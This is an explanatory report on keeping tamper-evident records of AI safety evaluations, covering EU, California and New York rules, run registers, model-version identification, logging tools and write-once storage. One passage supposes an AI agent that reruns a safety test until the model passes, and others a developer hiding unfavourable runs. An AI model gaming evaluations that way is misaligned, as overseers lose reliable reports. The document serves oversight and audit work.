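The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires Signatories to keep a standard set of documentation for each model, including details of its architecture, training data and energy use. Under Measure 1.1, they must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model's release, a point on which the Act's Article 18 is less clear. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request any of the documentation. Companies that build products on the model receive the parts intended for them. Signatories need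 only consider publishing the rest.

Measure 1.3 requires Signatories to control this information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase covers disk faults and accidental overwrites, which nobody intends. It plausibly also covers a disgruntled employee's deliberate edit, because the company does not intend the change. It does not naturally describe a manager's order to replace an embarrassing figure, because then the company itself intends the alteration. The summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers instead to "unauthorized modification", which clearly covers the employee's edit but arguably not a change ordered by a manager with authority over the file.

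The rest of the Measure supports a better argument against the manager, which is that a falsified document has lost its integrity and is no longer good evidence of compliance. The Measure as a whole therefore probably prohibits the edit, but it specifies no control that would prevent or reveal it, and it only encourages Signatories to follow technical standards. Article 101 of the Act also allows the Commission to fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, but the Commission would still have to discover that the information was wrong.

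The standard documentation that Measure 1.3 covers does not include test results. Those come under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Its Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after the model's release, and to give it to the AI Office on request.

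This could cover the invented developer's refusal test if the requests concerned, for example, chemical weapons. But a detailed description need not include the 1,000 replies, and Measure 10.1 has no equivalent of the clause on alterations. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, although they need not collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. That saves work but makes gaps harder to notice.

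The chapter's requirement that evaluations be reproducible probably does more to make developers keep records. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on the results. A developer that has lost its prompts or its grader's code cannot meet this definition. A Signatory could show reproducibility by having a third party repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and a description of the computing environment. These are only examples, so the AI Office cannot count on receiving the files in every case.

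Repeating a test can also expose selective reporting. If the invented developer reported the run with 20 compliant replies but left out those with 46 and 31, an outsider who repeated the test would probably find more than 20. This check works only while the tested version still exists, and Measure 10.1 does not require Signatories to keep the weights of retired models.

Outside evaluators should keep their own full logs, because theirs may be the only complete copy. The Safety and Security chapter forbids Signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's runs without express permission, to protect the integrity of external tests.

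The chapter sets a shorter minimum period, five years, for records of serious incidents. According to its recitals, developers need to start keeping track before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. When a Signatory updates the safety report it sends to the AI Office, it must add a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

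### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly requires developers to publish information. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

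SB 53 does not require developers to keep the logs of the tests behind those summaries. Its only retention rule is that a developer that redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Misreporting how often a model refuses nerve-agent requests could break the ban, while misreporting how often it refuses to write phishing emails probably would not. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to the large developers.

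Without a duty to keep test logs, this ban still favours a dishonest developer that keeps poor records. The law's exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances partly offsets this, because a developer with complete logs can defend an honest mistake much more easily than one without them. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General, and their testimony may sometimes make up for missing records.

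### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring usable test records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in their safety assessments, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For a model deployed for eight years, they would have kept the records for 13 years, compared with ten under the EU's Code. A first violation could have cost up to $10 million.

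The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this duty. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a text much closer to California's. The new article requires developers to publish summaries of assessments and keep redacted information for five years, but it does not require them to record tests or retain the results. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

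The wording on false statements also changed. The original text banned developers from knowingly making false statements or omissions. The amended text mentions only materially false or misleading statements and adds California's good-faith exception. A prosecutor could still argue that publishing only the best of three runs is misleading, but could no longer rely on a separate ban on omissions.

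The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect around 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, so the duty to keep replicable test records may have applied for about a week before the governor signed the amendment. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps ask for fuller test results, although the Act does not expressly mention rules on retaining them.

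### Write-once storage, signatures and lists of runs

None of these laws requires write-once storage, a method better known from US rules for securities brokers. Measure 1.3's clause on unintended alterations comes closest, but a company could probably satisfy it with backups and ordinary access controls.

Only the AI Act requires signatures on test records, and it does not require them to be cryptographic. Annex IV is also unclear about whether the test logs must be signed or only the reports. A typed name at the end of a PDF might be enough, even though anyone could have added it.

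No law here requires a complete list of evaluation runs either. Annex IV covers "all test reports", but a run that crashed or that someone stopped may never have led to a report. Measure 10.1 covers evaluations under the Code but does not require a numbered list or mention failed attempts. Even New York's original duty covered only tests and results "used in any assessment", so the invented developer could have argued that it never used the runs with 46 and 31 compliant replies.

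An auditor who wants records of every run will therefore usually have to get access by agreement. The developer's own promises may help, because both state laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework. A company that promises in its framework to log every run takes on a duty that the legislature did not impose.

### Standards for logging and quality management

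Technical standards could add detail to the European duties. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The main standards on AI logging were still drafts in mid-2026.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), mostly concerns systems in use. It lists events that should trigger a log entry, such as software errors, unusual inputs and suspected attacks, and has a section on third-party access. One short clause covers logging model development so that auditors can examine it.

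The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on storage, retention and log protection. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* describes the draft as intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and on EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act that was still unfinished at the time.

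ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how organisations of any size manage their AI work. Europe's standards bodies have since adopted it. An auditor should not treat a certificate under the standard as evidence that a particular test log is complete or unaltered.

| Law or code | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Who may demand it |
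|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test reports | 10 years from market release | National authorities |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (same dates) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logs of the system in use | At least 6 months | National authorities, from providers |
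| Code of Practice, Transparency Measures 1.1 to 1.3 | Signatories with general-purpose models | Model documentation, including old versions | 10 years from market release | AI Office; companies building on the model, in part |
| Code of Practice, Safety Measure 10.1 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Descriptions of evaluations and their results | At least 10 years from market release | AI Office |
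| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody named |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (repealed) | Large developers | Test details sufficient for replication | Deployment plus 5 years | Nobody named |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody named |

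## Recording who ran an evaluation and on which system version

No law yet requires a complete list of evaluation runs, so a developer that wants outsiders to trust its results has to keep one voluntarily. It must start the list before the first run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards from the surviving files.

### From registration to correction

Before a run starts, the operator enters it in a register, a numbered list on a server that the test team cannot edit. The operator records the test, the system version, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the rule for excluding items. The server assigns the next number to the run. The run keeps that number even if it crashes or never starts, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering.

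A register does not include runs that nobody registered. The developer can make unregistered runs harder by setting the test program to start only with a run number from the register. An auditor can also look for them by comparing the register with records that other teams keep, such as bills for computing time. If the model's server handled 1,000 test requests on a day with no registered run, the developer needs to explain those requests.

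The operator then pins the inputs, such as the model and dataset, to particular files. The test program computes a digest of each file and checks that the code has no unsaved changes. A dataset's name is not enough to identify the examples used. When Batzner and colleagues repeated published runs from HELM, an evaluation framework, they could not compare the results on one benchmark because the two runs had drawn different examples. Both had followed the same procedure, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Comparing digests of the selected examples would have revealed the difference.

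The program saves each reply as it arrives, along with every error and retry. Saved replies can reveal technical faults that aren't visible from the verdict alone. In another of the HELM comparisons, a model's official replies were blank and scored zero, while the repeat run produced text. An automatic grader might count a blank reply to a harmful request as a refusal because it contains nothing harmful, making the model look safer than it is.

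After the last reply arrives, the program closes the record by writing the end time, the outcome and a count that accounts for every item. It also computes a digest of the whole record for later checks.

From then on, people correct the record only by adding to it. Each correction has a date and gives the original entry, the new one, the reason and the person responsible. The invented developer's grader counted a refusal as compliant, so the closed record should still show 21 compliant replies, followed by a correction that brings the total to 20.

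### A sample record

The invented developer's 2.0% could rest on a record like this one.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 417, registered 9 March 2026, 09:02 UTC | Whether the developer ran the same test at other times |
| Operator | R. Osei, personal account | Who controlled the run and can answer questions about it |
| Approver | L. Brandt, 09:30, before the start | Whether anyone else agreed to the plan before seeing results |
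| Weights digest | 9f2c…e41a | Which weights produced the replies |
| Serving software | Inference engine 2.8, 8-bit precision | Whether a difference from another run comes from the server |
| System prompt | Full text, version 12 | Whether the model had extra instructions to be cautious |
| Tools | None | Whether the model could search the web or run code |
| Safeguards | Input filter 3.1 on; no output filter | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request |
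| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; 2,048-token limit; one attempt | Whether more attempts or longer replies would have raised the rate |
| Dataset version | Harmful requests, version 4; 1,000 items; digest 51d0…77ab | Whether the developer used milder requests than before |
| Grader version | Grader model digest c83e…09f4; instructions, version 7 | Whether a better score reflects a more lenient grader |
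| Code commit | 7c1e09b, no unsaved changes | How the program counted errors and blank replies |
| Start and end | 10:00 to 12:14 UTC | Whether registration and approval came first |
| Errors | 7 timeouts; the program retried each once | Whether retries replaced unwelcome replies |
| Exclusions | None | Whether the percentage covers every item |
| Result at closing | 21 of 1,000 | What the run originally produced |
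| Correction 1 | 10 March, M. Ito: item 638 is a refusal; new total 20 | Why the published figure differs from the original |

Writing "none" is better than leaving a blank, which could also mean that nobody checked. Suppose the model had complied with 30 of 1,000 requests and the developer had dropped ten of those replies as "malformed". The result would be 20 of 990, which still rounds to 2.0%. The rate over all 1,000 requests would be 3.0%, above the developer's 2.5% limit.

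The approver needs to be someone other than the operator. The time of approval matters as much as the approver's name, because Brandt could agree only to a plan at 09:30 but would be approving a result at 12:30, when the score was already visible.

A large model's weights usually fill many files, so the program can list the digest of each file and then compute one digest of the list. That digest doesn't identify the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Batzner and colleagues point out that a different version of the engine can change the results, so the record has a separate field for serving software.

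### Why a model name is not a version

Many logs have only a model name where the sample record has a weights digest. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim about a system "bound" if the system's name leads to the same configuration for every time, place and user the claim is meant to cover. An unbound claim may be correct about the system tested, but later readers can't use the name to find that system again.

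Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and points them to a new model at each release, with two weeks' notice by email. According to the copy of Google's release notes on Tech Dev Notes (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash became the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" on 19 May 2026. Two logs with that name, one from 18 May and one from 20 May, would therefore describe different models.

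A model name's format doesn't show whether the name always refers to the same version. Anthropic uses "claude-sonnet-4-6" permanently for one snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update. But "claude-sonnet-4-5", from the previous generation, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. A tester therefore has to look up the provider's naming rule and should save a dated copy of it with the evaluation record.

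Even a dated model name may not identify the exact system version. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply, which the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name. The most consistent was a dated snapshot from May 2024, whose most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8% of replies.

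The study shows that a tester cannot use the fingerprint as a version number. It does not show that OpenAI changed the weights, because the company hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a different server or a software update might change it. The study counted fingerprints and did not measure whether the model behaved differently. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface omits it.

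Models' outputs provide stronger evidence that models change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. Each check requested a single token, roughly a word or part of one, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services. All but three involved models whose weights are public, where users might have expected the most stability. The changes remain suspected because outsiders cannot see their cause. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

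Developers who test their own models can avoid names that move between versions, but they may still test one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and release a later one under the same name. Outside auditors often test a pre-release model too, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that they then need to know whether the public received the same system. If the developer records a digest of the weights for both the test and the release, anyone with the two records can compare them in seconds.

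A system version includes more than the model's weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates caused altered system prompts to reach users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Changing a system prompt or a filter setting leaves the weights digest unchanged. If the invented developer loosens its input filter after customers complain about blocked questions, the 2.0% figure no longer applies to the product, even though the weights are the same. The sample record therefore gives the prompt, tools and safeguards their own versions.

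### When the tester sees only an API

An outside tester usually reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's servers, and so cannot compute a weights digest or inspect the filters. The tester should enter "not disclosed by provider" in those fields instead of guessing from the model's name.

Other details can partly make up for this. The tester should use the most specific name available and record the names in both the request and the reply, since the name in the reply is sometimes more specific. Batzner and colleagues give an example in which a logged request for "gpt-4o-mini" turns out to refer to the snapshot dated 18 July 2024. The tester should also record the account, the region and the exact times, because a provider may serve different configurations to different users while it tries out an update.

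The provider's own ID for each request is especially useful because an auditor can later give the provider the IDs and ask which weights and filters handled the requests. UK AISI's Inspect stores these IDs for several major providers, except when it sends requests in batches. The provider can only answer if it has kept its own records of the requests, so a tester should ask soon after the run and file the answer with the log.

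A tester can also look for changes from outside by sending a fixed set of prompts before the run, after it, and again whenever somebody wants to rely on the result. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced Stability Monitor, a tool that repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the spread of answers over time. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model version, inference software and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory.

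Matching answers are weaker evidence than a matching digest. A provider that knows the prompts could adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If the answers change on the secret prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

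The tester's claim should also be narrower than the developer's. The record can support the claim that "the service called assistant-2026-02 complied with 20 of 1,000 requests from a British account on 9 March". To claim that "Assistant complies with 2.0% of harmful requests", the tester would have to assume that the service was the same for everyone and has not changed since.

### When an AI agent launches or grades the run

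When an AI agent starts a run, the record needs separate entries for the agent, its version and the person who authorised the run, instead of a single entry for the operator. For run 417, these might be "eval-runner-2, own account", "release 5.3, with digests of its model, instructions and tools", and "L. Brandt, 9 March, up to three runs of this test".

Suppose an engineer, thinking of crashes, instructs the agent to "rerun failed tests". The agent also reruns any test in which the model exceeds the 2.5% limit, and it stops at the first pass. It has then tested the model into compliance, though nobody intended this. A record naming only Brandt would suggest that Brandt chose the reruns, while one naming only the agent would leave no person answerable for letting it start them. The record also needs the agent's version, because without it investigators could not recover the instruction that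 caused the problem.

The authorisation should state a limit, as Brandt's does, and the agent's account should not be able to raise that limit or approve a plan. If the agent passes work to a second agent, that agent needs its own account, as a second person would, and an entry that points back to the first agent.

These safeguards depend on the developer's own account system. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, agents have no shared, verifiable way to confirm that another agent was authorised to make a request. An outside auditor who reads "authorised by L. Brandt" should therefore ask to see the approval made from Brandt's own account, rather than rely on the agent's statement that it exists.

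The record needs the same entries for a grading agent. It should also show clearly whether the grader runs on the model under test, because a grader that does may miss the same things the model misses.

### Software and formats for these records

Developers can build on the design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which describes a record that covers a model from its training data to incidents after release. Small programs add events to a shared list, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. People can also add events by approving a step, waiving a control for a stated reason, or making a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete.

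Every event has the same core fields, including an ID, the time, the "actor" responsible, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. Each event also has a digest that links it to the previous one, which makes the log tamper-evident. An organisation can require one event before another, such as an approval before any deployment. A developer could likewise require a registration before any evaluation.

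The three researchers also published a small Python library that implements part of the design. It attaches to a common training program and records the settings and overall scores of each evaluation, so an auditor who wanted the 1,000 replies would need a separate log. The paper's sample entry shows how a well-protected record can still be uninformative. It lists the actor as "Data Eng" and the dataset version as "latest", so a reader couldn't tell which person registered the dataset or what it contained at the time.

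Inspect records far more about a single run. Besides the fields described earlier, UK AISI's reference page lists fields for the IDs of the test items, any limit on how many items were used, changes to settings during the run, and the errors that caused each retry. Inspect also records "model fallbacks", when a different model took over from the one requested. Without that field, an auditor would not know if a few of the 1,000 replies came from another model.

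Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or is interrupted. A retry creates a second file and reuses the items already completed, so the final log can combine replies from two sessions. If a "latest" model name switched to a new model between the sessions, the score would combine results from two models. Each item has its own start time, so an auditor can check for this.

Inspect has no dedicated field for the operator, the person who approved the run or a weights digest. (Its "approval" setting concerns which tools an agent may use.) Its run IDs are unique but not consecutive, so a deleted log leaves no gap in the numbering. A developer can make up for most of these omissions by entering the register number, names and digests in Inspect's free-form metadata field when the run starts. Whoever starts the run can type anything there, so an auditor should compare the entries with the register.

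Every Eval Ever, the shared format that Batzner and colleagues maintain, is instead meant for comparing results from many sources, including old papers and leaderboards, so it requires very little information. A valid record must state when it was created, but need not state when the evaluation took place. It must also describe the source of the result, and a field in that description shows whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the evaluation.

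| Sample record | Ojewale and colleagues | Inspect | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | Unique event ID | Unique run ID | Unique record ID |
| Operator | "Actor" on each event | No set field | Organisation only |
| Approver | Approval event with name, reason and scope | No set field | No set field |
| Weights digest | Part of the design | Model name only | Model name only |
| System prompt and tools | In deployment events | In the conversation and run plan | Optional |
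| Safeguards | In deployment events | Rules and monitors for agents | Only as additional details |
| Sampling settings | In deployment events | Yes | Optional |
| Dataset version | Version, with optional digest | Name, location and item IDs | Source, with optional digest per item |
| Grader version | No set field | Grader's name and settings | Optional |
| Code commit | Part of the design | Yes | Name and version of the test software |
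| Start and end | Time of each event | Yes | Time of the run, optional |
| Errors and exclusions | Only as free-form details | Errors, retries and invalidated items | Errors, optional per item |
| Corrections | New event | Edit history, which an editor can bypass | New record replaces the old one (proposed) |

None of the three assigns consecutive numbers, so a developer needs a separate register with any of them. Every Eval Ever also assumes one model per record. When a reviewer asked about systems that route requests among several models, the reply in EvalEval's *Review summary* was that a later, more modular version would support them.

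There is little evidence that these tools help auditors. Ojewale and colleagues show that their library runs, and they apply the design to two imagined incidents, one at a bank and one at a healthcare provider. They describe the extra work for developers as modest but do not measure it, and they do not study how auditors use such records, leaving that to future research.

Batzner and colleagues tested their format by converting the official HELM records and their own repeat runs of three models on 14 benchmarks, then comparing scores item by item. This comparison revealed the reordered dataset and the blank replies. On a third benchmark, about 8% of the scores differed, which they attribute to randomness in the models' answers. They add that when a record lacks details of how a provider served the model, the format can reveal a discrepancy without showing its cause.

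These details are usually missing. On average across the collection's 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, the main setting for randomness. About 98% of all results don't identify the service that ran the model. People compiled many of these records later from papers and leaderboards, when the information was no longer available. Even if a format has a field for the temperature, somebody has to save the value during the run.

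## Write-once storage and its audit-trail alternative

After a test program closes a run's record, the developer has to keep it unchanged for years, usually on storage that its own engineers manage. US securities brokers have faced the same problem since 1997, when their regulator began accepting electronic records on condition that nobody could rewrite or erase them. Since 2023, brokers have also been allowed to use ordinary storage if they can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

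### Rule 17a-4 and the brokers' complaints

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks brokers' conduct largely from records the brokers keep themselves, much as an AI auditor works from a developer's logs. Its Rule 17a-4, published in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep daily trade records for six years and business messages for three.

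According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC doubted in 1997 whether electronic storage was reliable, accessible and hard to forge. It therefore required brokers to keep electronic records in write-once, read-many (WORM) storage, with a duplicate in the same format. Brokers also had to give an outside party enough access to download the records for regulators.

Brokers came to see the WORM copy as an expensive duplicate. Their working systems update with every trade, while a WORM copy is a snapshot of one moment, so many firms ran one system for business and another only for the regulator. The SEC (2022) summarised their complaints when it changed the rule. Fidelity, an investment firm, said WORM records were so hard to search that examiners usually asked for data from the ordinary systems. The SEC agreed that its staff seldom requested the WORM copy, except when they suspected someone had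 altered a record.

That exception is the best argument for WORM storage. A locked copy is worth keeping unopened for five years if it settles a dispute in the sixth. But faults in an unopened copy can go unnoticed, as J.P. Morgan found out in 2019.

In 2017, several trade associations asked the SEC to replace the WORM requirement with a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", a standard the regulator of US futures markets had recently adopted. The SEC refused because an examiner can't easily test whether controls are appropriate. The audit-trail option is easier to test because an examiner can pick a changed record and check whether the broker can produce the original.

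### What each option demands

A broker that chooses WORM must keep its records only in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. It must also be able to show who entered each record and any changes.

With an audit trail, people may change or delete a record, but the system must log each change or deletion and when it happened. If a person did it, the system must also log their name or a unique identifier. The SEC limited this requirement to individuals because, as one commenter had pointed out, automated processes make many of the changes. The trail must also contain whatever else is needed to recreate the original record. If an engineer changes a total from 21 to 20, a line of text giving both numbers is enough, but if the engineer deletes a log of 1,000 replies, the system needs a full copy of it.

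Under both options, the system must automatically check that it has stored each record completely and accurately. It must be able to export records in a format people can read and in one that common software can use. It also needs a backup or another way to keep records accessible if the main system fails. Brokers may use one option for some records and the other for the rest. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of WORM storage for emails and an audit trail for trade records.

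The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as WORM storage does. Whether it succeeds depends on who controls the trail, because the rule requires the trail to be secure but doesn't specify how. An AI developer that chooses an audit trail should therefore keep it where the people who run the tests can't edit it, for example in WORM storage.

### Why drafts are exempt

The SEC's first proposal would have required brokers to recreate every interim version of a record as well as the original. Firms replied that their systems couldn't always do this, and the SEC dropped the requirement. It explained that the audit trail is meant to protect the records that other rules already require, without adding new ones. For example, a broker must keep an itemised daily record of all its trades. Its software may update the underlying information hundreds of times during the day, but the audit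 trail only has to cover the finished daily record.

This exemption is safe for brokers because the daily record must include every trade, so a broker can't leave out a bad trade by calling it a draft. AI developers have no equivalent rule, so the hypothetical developer could describe its runs with 46 and 31 compliant replies as drafts of the run with 20, and delete them.

A developer can close this gap by deciding in advance what counts as a final record. If every run in the register must produce one, including runs that crash, then the records of all three runs need protection. A running total on an engineer's screen or an unfinished paragraph of the report can still count as a draft.

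### From optical disks to retention locks

The SEC wrote the 1997 rule with optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. Its *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares the method to burning a music CD, whose playlist couldn't be changed afterwards. The disk physically prevented changes to the records, but somebody could still break it or swap it for another, so brokers had to give each disk a serial number and a date.

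In 2003 the SEC accepted systems that prevent changes through a combination of hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. WORM storage today is usually a program that blocks changes and deletions on rewritable disks, so its strength depends on who can change the program's settings.

Amazon S3, a widely used cloud storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, lets customers lock stored files, called objects, with a feature called Object Lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, most users can't overwrite or delete a locked object, but an administrator with a special permission can. The request must include an instruction to override the lock, but Amazon's web console adds it by default, so an administrator with the permission who clicks "delete" will succeed.

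In compliance mode, no user, including the account's root user, can overwrite or delete the object before its retention date. Nobody can shorten the retention period or switch the object back to governance mode, although users with the right permission can extend it. The only way to delete the object early is to delete the entire AWS account.

A file's retention date can be set on the file itself or come from a default set on the bucket. The file's own setting overrides the default, so a program could upload a log with a one-day lock to a bucket whose default is ten years. The bucket's owner can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period. A maximum is useful too, because nobody can undo a mistaken 100-year lock in compliance mode.

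A legal hold protects an object in the same way but has no end date. Any user with the relevant permission can place or remove one. If the retention period has ended when someone removes the hold, the object loses its protection at once.

In September 2026 Amazon added event holds, which start a record's retention period when a later event occurs. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) gives the completion of an audit as an example. The period can last from one day to 100 years, according to AWS. Event holds suit the EU's Code of Practice, which requires some developers to keep descriptions of their evaluations for ten years after a model's release. A developer that tests a model in March 2027 may not know when, or whether, it will release the model. It can place an event hold with a ten-year duration on the record and lift the hold on the day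 of release. If it releases the model on 1 September 2027, the record stays locked until 1 September 2037.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Changes and deletion by most users | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Changes and deletion by every user | Someone who can delete the whole account |
| Bucket's default period | Uploads with no lock at all | Anyone who can set a shorter period on a file, unless the bucket has a minimum |
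| Legal hold | Changes and deletion until removal | Anyone with permission to remove holds |
| Event hold | Changes and deletion until a set time after the event | Someone who lifts the hold early and so starts the period too soon |

A developer can limit the harm from an early release of an event hold by also setting a minimum retention date. Amazon then applies whichever date is later.

Records in cloud storage can be lost if the provider deletes an account over unpaid bills. WilmerHale notes that the SEC considers a cloud contract inconsistent with its rules if it lets the provider delete or withhold a broker's records for non-payment. An AI developer has no such rule to rely on and should negotiate a contract that forbids both. It could also keep a second copy in an account owned by another organisation, which would help if the developer went bankrupt.

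Object Lock protects each version of a file separately. If an engineer uploads an edited log under the same name as the locked one, Amazon accepts it as a new version. Anyone who opens the file by name then sees the edited log, although the original is still stored. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, but Amazon only adds a marker that hides the file. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of all versions and markers, and open the earliest version.

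### Two failures

In December 2016, FINRA, which regulates US securities firms under the SEC's oversight, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million. Two Wells Fargo companies jointly paid the largest fine, $4 million, according to The DI Wire's *LPL and 11 other Broker-Dealers Fined for Poor Customer Record Protection*. FINRA found that the firms had kept important records in systems that allowed changes, in most cases for prolonged periods. At some firms this affected hundreds of millions of records. It also found that the firms' procedures and supervision were deficient, and that three of the firms had not kept some required records at all. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

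FINRA penalised the firms because people could have altered the records, but it did not allege that anyone had. The faults spanned several systems and types of record at each firm. An AI developer should therefore check every place where it keeps evidence, because locking the bucket that holds evaluation logs doesn't protect approvals that people gave by email.

Singer (2023), in *Securities Industry Commentator*, quotes the SEC's June 2023 order against J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage firm. In 2016 the firm began a project to delete old messages it no longer had to keep, but the deletions kept failing. While trying to fix the problem in June 2019, employees ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018, which the firm still had to keep. They thought this was safe because the company that managed the archive had stated in writing that a retention setting protected all such messages.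 In fact, the setting was missing from the one place where the firm needed it.

The archive company had not applied the setting to one email domain, which retail banking staff used. The deletion tasks permanently erased about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes. Messages under a legal hold survived, according to Global Relay's *SEC says JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million emails*.

Nobody noticed until about four months later, in October 2019, when a team collecting documents for legal cases found that messages were missing. The firm told the SEC in January 2020. At least 12 investigations had asked for messages that no longer existed. Eight of these were the SEC's own, and the firm told only one of those eight teams that its documents were incomplete, as NBC Chicago reported from the order. The SEC called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable" and fined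 the firm $4 million.

The staff deleted the messages by mistake. A simple test might have saved them: putting a dummy message in each email domain and trying to delete it permanently. AI developers can do the same with a dummy log in each bucket, but they need to request permanent deletion of a specific version, because an ordinary delete request returns a success message whether or not the lock works.

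J.P. Morgan later set its own retention coding instead of relying on the archive company's. It also banned deletion tasks for periods the rules still covered and required a senior officer to approve any deletion task.

### What to lock, and when

An AI developer can decide how to store each file by working through these questions in order.

1. Does the file contain personal data, passwords or other material that the developer may have to delete? If so, remove or encrypt that material before locking anything.
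2. Is the file too large to keep in every version, as model weights often are? If so, choose which versions to keep and record a digest of the rest.
3. Does the file show what happened in a run, or who authorised it? If so, lock it in compliance mode. This covers the prompts, replies, verdicts, errors, settings, code, test items, approvals and corrections.
4. Do people have good reasons to keep changing the file? If so, use a system with an audit trail, and lock a copy whenever someone relies on the file. A table linking safety requirements to tests belongs here.
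5. If none of these applies, use ordinary storage and delete the file when it is no longer useful.

The test program should lock the record as soon as the run ends, before anyone reviews the results. Later corrections can go into separate locked files.

The output of a long run needs protection before the run ends. The program could send its output to locked storage after every 100 replies. If someone stops the run at reply 340 because the results look bad, the first 300 replies will already be locked. The program's account should be able to add files but not remove locks, and someone outside the test team should own the storage account.

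With early locking, a badly configured program can fill a bucket with useless files that nobody can delete for ten years. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first. A developer could do this for a week with dummy runs, then switch to compliance mode before the first real run.

### Weights too large to keep in every version

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints while training it, and keeping all of them for ten years would be expensive.

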